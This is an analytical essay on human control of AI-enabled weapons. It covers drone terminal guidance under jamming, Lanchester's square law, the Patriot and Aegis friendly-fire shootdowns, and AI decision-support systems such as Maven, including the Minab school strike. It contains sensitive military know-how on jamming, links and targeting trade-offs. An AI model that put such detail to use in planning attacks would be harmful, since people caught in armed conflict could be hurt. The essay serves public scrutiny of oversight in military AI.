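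How well that choice survives depends on the tracker. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that it does not classify what it is following. Such a tracker cannot detect that it has slipped from a tank to the tractor next to it. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

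Better software also lengthens the period in which nobody can intervene. CSIS reports that automatic recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds, which is long enough for a child to walk into view. If the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections during the dive.

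### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

In an example with invented numbers, a brigade launches 100 drones and 40 keep their link. Of those 40, 70% hit their targets, which gives 28 hits. If the 60 that lost their link have to land or fly home, the total stays at 28.

Now suppose the operators of those 60 drones had already locked on to targets when the link failed, and the drones are allowed to continue. If 60% of them hit, they add 36 hits and raise the total from 28 to 64. Few commanders would turn down that increase, since a person still chose every target.

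The gain from terminal guidance depends on when the link fails. If jammers along the front line cut off 30 of the 60 drones before their operators have seen anything to lock on to, terminal guidance can help only the remaining 30. Those 30 score 18 hits, which brings the total to 46. The drones that were cut off are still in the air, armed and with working cameras but no targets, and the brigade can either bring them home or let them search.

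Suppose the brigade lets the 30 drones search with software that recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes only 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road where 90 of every 100 vehicles are civilian, the software flags nine of the 10 military vehicles and four or five of the civilian ones, so a third of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If all 30 drones attack a flagged vehicle and 60% hit, they destroy six civilian vehicles and 12 military ones, which raises the brigade's total of correct hits from 46 to 58. In a sector that civilians have left, the same software would make none of these mistakes, so a commander can't judge how dangerous it will be from a test of the software alone.

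### How good are the figures from the war?

The available figures on gains from terminal guidance and losses from jamming come from people with different reasons for giving them, not from published, controlled tests. CSIS names pilot error, jamming, blocked signals and moving targets as the main reasons that drones miss, but does not say how many drones are lost to each.

| Subject | Figure | Where it comes from |
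|---|---|---|
| Success of most small first-person-view drone missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| Success with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | The same interviews |
| Success with autonomous navigation | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Interviews with military organisations and companies |
| Lock-on range of ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit | 1 km | Product claim reported by CSIS |
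| Fastest vehicle that VGI-9 can hit | 80 km/h | Product claim reported by CSIS |
| Range at which first-person-view drone cameras fail to recognise targets | 500 m | A Ukrainian drone manufacturer, reported by ISW |

The jump to 70–80% matters most for the argument. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on it, which gives it some support, but some of them make or sell the equipment. CSIS summarises it as a three- to fourfold improvement, although its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the gain is 1.4 to 2.7 times. Operators also define success generously, counting a strike within a "reasonable" radius even though the drone may miss the weak point that would destroy a tank.

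*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published three months later by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, gave a less favorable account. One Ukrainian manufacturer had spent almost two years testing drones with machine vision, software that locks on to an image of the target, and called the technology "raw". It normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but it struggled with moving targets on the quadcopters that soldiers use near the front. Another company's chief executive complained that Russian forces had put their jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so crews had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. Terminal guidance cannot help if the drone loses contact and never gets its target in view.

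Both accounts could be right about different drones. AI has also become more common on drones since then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By April 2026, according to Bondar, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya had basic AI functions as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

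Manufacturers have also claimed more autonomy than the evidence supports. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, and descriptions of the upgraded weapon emphasise its automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like manual steering.

A weapon without an operator can still be jammed. GMLRS, an American guided rocket, needs no pilot and combines satellite and inertial navigation. Ukraine's armed forces told RUSI researchers that the rocket's share of successful hits fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–2024 and often about 8% in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences shot down more of the rockets over that period, so jamming explains only part of the fall. Jamming is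 one reason developers are adding cameras that compare the ground below with stored images.

### Have drones chosen their own targets?

A drone found with no antenna was not being steered by radio, but it may have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. To tell which, investigators need evidence of what its software was programmed to detect.

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is the leading candidate for full autonomy, and the evidence for this has become stronger. Examples that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but had a computer capable of running recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

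The best-known incident is less convincing. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar treats this as a sign that the group made its own decision. But some drones recovered after the incident still had modems, so an operator may have been able to intervene. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also notes that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can fly the V2U using its camera. According to the article, such a drone should recognise howitzers and armoured vehicles fairly easily. But both armies travel to the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly tell from a family's car unless it saw soldiers in uniform get in.

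The most detailed evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones attacked a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The drone that killed them was a Molniya, one of a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. It had a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna for contacting an operator. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see stored images of the terrain and, they said, code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

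The investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, where its software picked out something to hit, such as a propane tank. Whether the Pentagon would call the weapon autonomous depends on whether the station was the target or only the area to search. The three civilians it killed were in danger from the moment someone selected a working petrol station. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts. They let reporters photograph the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

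Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such weapons. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

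Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack, is an exception, but less is at stake because its intended targets have nobody on board. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* says that full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine and that most systems use software to cross jammed areas or complete an attack that a person began. The war therefore gives much stronger evidence of demand for terminal guidance than of demand for machines that choose their own targets.

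### Could better links do the job instead?

If better equipment kept 90 of the brigade's 100 drones connected and 70% of those hit, the brigade would get 63 hits, one fewer than with terminal guidance in the favourable version of the case. An operator could watch each of the 90 attacks and call it off until the last moment. On these numbers, the brigade would gain little by letting drones finish attacks without an operator.

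Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by unreeling a thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light. Russian forces began using them in significant numbers in mid-2024, when machine vision was still unreliable, and ISW found that both sides had prioritised fibre over machine vision. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

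That is hard to reconcile with Michael Carey's argument in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He calls the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" in Ukraine, because jamming often ends human involvement at lock-on, hundreds of metres before impact. Carey concedes that fibre-optic links cannot be jammed. One large Ukrainian force now normally flies with such links.

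A fibre-optic cable adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight. Bondar lists avoiding these drawbacks as an advantage of the Molniya's automatic guidance, which resists jamming without a cable. The same design can also use both approaches. In November 2026, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russian forces had stepped up their use of Molniyas on cables.

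Relays shorten the distance between a drone and the transmitter it receives from. If another drone passes on the operator's signal from 2 kilometres away instead of 10, the signal is 25 times stronger. Russia now builds mesh networks, in which each drone can forward data for the others, into long-range attack drones. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how this lets operators steer them by live video over Kyiv. These weapons once flew to fixed coordinates, but a person can now choose the target at the end of the flight. Better links have increased human control in this case and have also made the attacks more precise.

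Satellite links work across hills and long distances, but they leave the user dependent on whoever runs the service. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink network on 1 February 2026. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reported that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply routes at longer ranges, and that Russia was looking for substitutes, including mesh networks. Ukraine is also vulnerable, and in October 2026 Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* described the disruptions as a threat to its progress against Russia's jet-powered drones.

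Manufacturers can make radios more resistant to jamming if buyers ask for it. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, written with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The X2 stayed on fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it. Skydio's later X10D resists jamming and navigates without satellites. In a demonstration it organised in Ukraine, the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft against seven powerful jammers at once. On a later flight, the aircraft went 95 kilometres into contested territory and found an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then struck with rockets. Both flights used hardened links and software for navigating without satellites. The V-BAT can stay up for eight to ten hours, which can justify equipment that would be wasted on a single-use attack drone.

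For those cheap drones, autonomy costs less than a better radio. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a terminal guidance module for about $50 to $100, while the simplest attack drones cost around $400. The cost of putting a better radio on each drone matters to an army that buys millions of them.

Russia has also started fitting jammers to the rear of its Shahed long-range drones to break the links of Ukrainian interceptors. When an interceptor is 50 metres behind a Shahed and 10 kilometres from its operator, a jammer with the same power as the operator's transmitter produces a signal 40,000 times stronger at the interceptor's receiver. No practical increase in the transmitter's power would make up for that. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* cites a US analyst who considers the early results mixed, and a senior Ukrainian official played down the change.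 If the jammers work, they will add to the case for interceptors that can finish an attack without an operator.

The operators and antennas that links depend on are also targets. Russia's elite Rubicon drone unit hunts Ukrainian operators, antennas and satellite terminals. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. Fedorov wants to move operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Flying drones from that far away makes long-distance links more important, and cables from the front line are not enough on their own.

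Even with a perfect link, the pilot still chooses the target. ISW reports that Russian pilots of first-person-view drones in southern Ukraine have hit obvious civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". These drones let pilots see what they are about to hit, which ought to protect civilians. A United Nations inquiry concluded that the attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

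## Does the need for speed and fire superiority push people out of decisions?

An operator with a perfect link can still lose a fight by taking too long to approve a strike. Armies therefore want to fire faster, and a mathematical model from the First World War shows how much they can gain by doing so.

### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the law in 1916. He imagined two forces whose units can all see and aim at one another. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemy units are still shooting and how often each one hits. Let A and B be the number of units left on the two sides, and a and b the hits per minute that one unit on each side scores.

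A's losses per minute = b × B

B's losses per minute = a × A

Under these equations, the quantity (a × A²) − (b × B²) stays constant throughout the battle because both terms fall at the same rate, 2 × a × b × A × B per minute.

If forces A and B each start with 100 units and differ only in that A fires twice as fast, then a is 2, b is 1, and the constant is (2 × 100²) − (1 × 100²), or 10,000. When B has no units left, 2 × A² must equal 10,000, so A is the square root of 5,000, or about 71. The faster force has destroyed 100 units and lost about 29. If each unit of the slower force scores one hit every ten minutes, the whole fight lasts about six minutes.

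Human review affects this result because it adds to the time between shots. A crew that spends 40 seconds getting approval and 20 seconds aiming fires once a minute. If it cuts approval to 10 seconds, it fires twice as fast with the same weapon. If the enemy does the same, the fight is even again, but both sides now have only 10 seconds to review each target. Whichever side goes back to 40 seconds first will be at a disadvantage. Simonetti and Tripodi discuss forecasts that this process will end in "hyperwar", in which machines respond to each other almost instantly and humans make almost no decisions.

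An army can also make up for slower fire with more units, because the formula squares the number of units but not their rate of fire. A slower force of 141 would fight the faster force of 100 to a draw, so an army that wants to keep its 40 seconds can buy 41 more drones for every hundred, if it can also find the crews to operate them.

The model leaves out several things that matter for human control. It assumes that every hit is on an enemy unit. If a quarter of the faster side's hits are on something else, its rate drops from 2 to 1.5 and it finishes with 58 units. If half are, it has no advantage left. The equations count the destruction of a civilian bus only as a wasted shot. The model also assumes unlimited ammunition, although a force that fires twice as fast uses up its ammunition twice as fast.

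*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), which extends the law, notes that the law assumes both sides are exposed to aimed fire. When both sides are concealed and shoot blindly into an area, losses also depend on how many targets are in it, and the faster force ends up with about 50 units. Range matters too. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm of drones defending against another. Below a critical weapon range, the attacking swarm was as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. This result applies only to the simulated scenario, but it suggests that shooting faster does little to make up for inadequate range.

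Lanchester's model also assumes that both sides are already shooting. In a tense border area, a quick response to a false alarm could start the battle, so a human reviewer, though slow, is more valuable there than a higher rate of fire.

### How many reviewers does a headquarters need?

The number of reviewers needed is the number of targets per hour, times the minutes per target, divided by 60. If software proposes 240 targets an hour and each needs five minutes, the headquarters needs 20 people reviewing without a break.

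With four reviewers, each target gets one minute. If each review takes five minutes instead, the four get through 48 targets in the first hour and leave 192 waiting, which is another four hours of work. Most of the vehicles on the list will have moved by then. A commander can add staff, accept fewer targets or shorten the review, and only shortening the review has no immediate drawback. In one minute a reviewer can look at the image and the software's label, but will struggle to check the list of protected sites or ask another unit what it sees.

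An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that something like this is already happening in Ukraine, where safeguards are "preserved in name" while the number of targets outgrows what operators can review. Its main example is Avengers, an AI platform connected to Delta. Avengers searches drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which raises the article's question of when exhausted analysts start to rubber-stamp what it finds.

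That number is less overwhelming than it looks. Spending five minutes on each of 12,000 detections would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours a week. A national headquarters could find 25 analysts, but a front-line brigade might not, since Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, according to the same article. Many of the detections are presumably repeat sightings, or vehicles that no available weapon can hit.

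The article gives no review times or approval rates for Ukraine, and no case of a Ukrainian reviewer approving a target without checking it. Ukrainian officials say Avengers filters information for people, who still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. In the drone crews that CSIS describes, three to six people work on a single strike, so they are not overloaded. The evidence from the front shows a serious risk of nominal review but doesn't establish how often it happens. Armies could find out through regular audits of how often people overrule the software, which the Cipher Brief article proposes. It suggests treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning.

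### Why missile defence came first

Air defence crews were short of time decades before AI became a concern. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, describes how gunners in the Second World War still tracked aircraft by hand, using sights that corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and missiles then left crews less time to respond. After Soviet-supplied boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967, the United States developed Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an operator's command.

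A missile that skims the waves, for example, may stay below a ship's horizon until it is 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it then takes 50 seconds to come within 10 kilometres of the ship. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second takes 11 seconds to travel 10 kilometres, so to hit the missile at that distance, the crew has 39 seconds to detect it, identify it and launch. If the missile also flies at 900 metres a second, the crew has less than six seconds.

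On land, Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had a little longer. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an Iraqi Al Samoud missile's entire flight lasted three to four minutes, and part of that time passed before a radar could identify the missile.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and the system won't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting anything else. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic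 mode. Later upgrades let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, which left too little time for step-by-step human control, and crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War.

Aegis, the combat system on most large US warships, can track more than 100 targets and is automated "from detection to kill", according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a manager at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, said it could in theory run fully autonomously and that crews choose how far to trust it. He described "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless someone objects, and said there was "really no time for the operator to be in the loop".

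The crew still makes choices, but makes them earlier. A Navy specification for ships' manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes for combat systems in general. It also describes how sailors enter "doctrine", the rules that select and adjust automated reactions to threats. Under such a rule, the system might engage anything flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. The officer who approves the rule must anticipate every harmless object that could fit it.

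*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that the difference between approval and veto modes can disappear in practice. An operator who has only a few seconds to approve the computer's choice in effect has only a time-limited veto.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Coalition aircraft carried equipment to identify themselves as friendly, but this failed too. According to Energy Daily, the Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. The inquiry also blamed the software's generic criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, since no Iraqi aircraft that could have launched one were flying.

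The battery crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Washington think tank CNAS says in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If CNAS is right, requiring a person to approve each shot did not protect the Tornado, because the operator's information came from the software that had misidentified it.

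Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which allowed a second look before anything could fire. Days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot. Hawley says the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do.

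The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. But during the month in which those missiles arrived, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error rate of one in a million could produce a few disasters. The panel concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly, and it asked for more operator control.

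A crew's sense of the stakes can make it less cautious. The MIT slides compare thousands of possible deaths from failing to launch at a real missile with fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft. If the numbers were 1,000 and 10, a crew would minimize expected deaths by firing at any track with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. But the computer had classified the Tornado as a weapon aimed at the radar, so the likely victims of a real strike were the crew and people near them. The slides also note that no Patriot crew had ever died in combat.

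After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because a ballistic missile can land before permission arrives. Patriot did not have to stop any more Iraqi missiles, so nobody found out how much harm the delay would have done.

### Can people supervise a system this fast?

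Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely intervene lose practice, notice problems later and need time to work out what is happening. Hawley says an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army changed its training after 2003 to teach crews to question the computer, but he reports similar errors in later tests when events departed from the script.

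He also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most testing with operators until the design is nearly finished, when there is rarely time or money to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, however vigilant they were.

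Parts of the Patriot story recurred in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly F/A-18 jet over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's data link had failed for about three hours that evening and its friend-or-foe equipment was faulty, but the crew believed both were working. They thought all friendly aircraft had landed, mistook two returning jets for Houthi missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

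A person decided to shoot, and investigators found the decision wrong given all the information available to the captain. Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. But the confusion had built up over hours and the equipment faults over weeks, so a few more seconds might not have been enough. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The identification problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

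Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, suggest designs that might have helped. They want automation to warn its operators when it is compensating for a fault, so that it doesn't fail without notice. Except when there is almost no time, they also prefer "management by consent", where the machine waits for a person's agreement, to "management by exception", where a person steps in only to stop it. The essay proposes experiments but reports no results.

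Removing the automation would not end such accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down three American jets in March 2026. On 4 December 2026, another US aircraft hit an American F-16, as Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. However, CNAS notes that accidents with automated weapons can be larger in scale, because a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes.

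### When does speed actually matter?

Much of war is slower than missile defence. Staffs plan many strikes over hours or days, and a target such as a bridge will not move in that time. The research organisation CNA argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that common fears about AI weapons overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them. CNA (2018) also warns against putting too much faith in the person who fires the weapon, who may be tired, frightened or misinformed. It reports that the international force in Afghanistan had more success from 2009 by moving some critical tasks to earlier stages of targeting, so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

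Speeding up one step may also do little to speed up the whole chain. If a crew takes 30 minutes to find and identify a target, five to review it and 25 to get an aircraft there, dropping the review cuts the total time by only 8%. A faster search could save more time without removing the reviewer.

Ammunition can also set the limit. Of the 240 targets that software proposes in an hour, an artillery unit may have the shells and guns to attack 12, so one reviewer can spend five minutes on each. But if software chooses the 12, the reviewer never sees the 228 it ranked lower, some of which may have been better or safer to hit. Poor intelligence is a similar limit, since approving a strike faster doesn't help the crew find out who is inside a building.

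The missions in this table differ in what an extra minute costs.

| Mission | Time to decide | Cost of waiting | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a missile heading for a ship or town | Seconds to a few minutes | The missile may kill the people the system protects | The rules, the mode and sometimes whether to abort |
| Intercept a mass drone attack | Seconds per drone | Some drones get through | The rules, the area and when to stop |
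| Hit a launcher that is about to leave | Minutes | The launcher escapes and may fire again | The individual target, if staff are ready |
| Strike a bridge or depot | Hours or days | Usually a later strike | The target, weapon, timing and risk to civilians |

The case for delegation is strongest in the first two rows, and current US policy makes allowances for such defences. The Cipher Brief article argues that demanding approval for every interception in a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting Ukraine's Octopus interceptors fire under rules set beforehand. Even then, the mode should depend on what else is in the sky, because automatic fire that makes sense during a missile barrage over closed airspace is reckless when thousands of friendly flights are passing through.

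Commanders will argue most about the launcher, because a delay there can lead to deaths. They can often avoid the delay without dropping the review. Staff can check the surrounding area for protected sites before the launcher appears, keep a reviewer free for urgent targets and agree in advance which gun will fire. A headquarters has to commit people and time to these preparations whether or not a launcher appears.

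## How much judgment does a human approver exercise in an AI-assisted kill chain?

An officer with plenty of time to review a strike still depends on what the screen shows. Suppose a headquarters program has turned 60 detections into three proposed strikes, each with a weapon, a flight path and an estimate of civilian casualties. The officer can approve or reject each one. But the program has already set aside 57 detections, labelled the other three and chosen how to attack them, so the officer makes only a small part of the decision.

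### How software can settle a strike before approval

The process often starts with a label. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about real kinds of software, imagines an army whose algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity. In a month they flag twelve sites, which the army lists as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks have been coming and going. Every analyst who later opens the file sees the site described as a "potential target", although nobody yet knows what the trucks carry.

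Ranking comes next. In an invented example, a program scores targets out of 10 like this:

score = 0.6 × military value + 0.4 × chance of a hit

Two sites hold the same kind of rocket launcher, worth 8 points. The launcher beside a row of houses is easier to hit (9) than the one at the edge of a wood (7), so it scores 8.4 and the other scores 7.6. The formula has no term for civilians. If the engineers subtract 0.3 × civilian risk, and the risk is 8 beside the houses and 1 at the wood, the scores become 6.0 and 7.3 and the order reverses. Whoever chose the 0.3 weight, perhaps a year before the war, helped decide which launcher the officer sees first.

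The range of options on the screen can also be too narrow. A program that matches targets to weapons may offer a choice of three bombs but leave out watching the launcher for another hour or waiting until nightfall, when the houses may be empty. An experienced officer can think of these alternatives but then has to find someone to plan them, while the program's options are ready to approve.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI researcher, told Democracy Now! that targeting systems with low accuracy feed their results into one another. If three programs in a chain are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An officer who sees only the last program's confidence figure would take the chain's accuracy to be 90%.

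None of this makes the weapon autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because a person still selects the target. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) argues that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons are therefore very easy to meet, and that they distract from the decision-support systems the same companies are helping to build.

### What Maven does

The largest such system in US service is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon has put at the centre of its joint command network. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of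 attack and the munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes.

Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps was also widening access (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The user counts don't separate the people who approve strikes from those who only read the map.

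*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University, reported that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the output of the targeting operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is the best-known figure for the staff that Maven saves, but it compares an exercise with a war and measures output without counting mistakes. Some of the people missing from the smaller team had done work that computers do better, such as copying coordinates, but others would have been in a position to notice that something was wrong.

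Maven's recognition software was much less accurate than human analysts in Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, which cites the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for the analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and the Pentagon has since added newer models, but Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was already using the software in combat at the time. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify targets in strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars calls this the US military's first public statement of this kind about individual strikes.

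The campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and was far larger. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Neither man said how many proposed targets people had rejected, which would be better evidence of human judgment than the number struck.

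Accounts also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's large language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be describing the same lists. If so, the open question is how much work analysts did to turn a point of interest into a target, which no published account measures. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic and was preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026).

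### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead.

The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, and US targeting records still listed it as military. According to Gizmodo, summarising reporting by the New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody involved in the strike saw the analyst's note, because the computer systems holding the information did not share it.

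Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. These sources may have an interest in protecting a program that the Pentagon is expanding, but the dates support their account. The building was already mislabeled in 2019, years before Maven included a language model, so staff working entirely on paper could have bombed it from the same record.

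An indirect role for AI is harder to rule out. Semafor notes that public information showed a school on the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet understand why nobody had checked the outdated data several times before the strike. The pace of AI-assisted planning may have left no time for repeated checks, or the staff might have skipped them even with more time, for a site they had listed as military for years. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played any part.

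The military has been slow to account for the strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved many possible missteps. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Associated Press (2026) found that, more than 120 days after the attack, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

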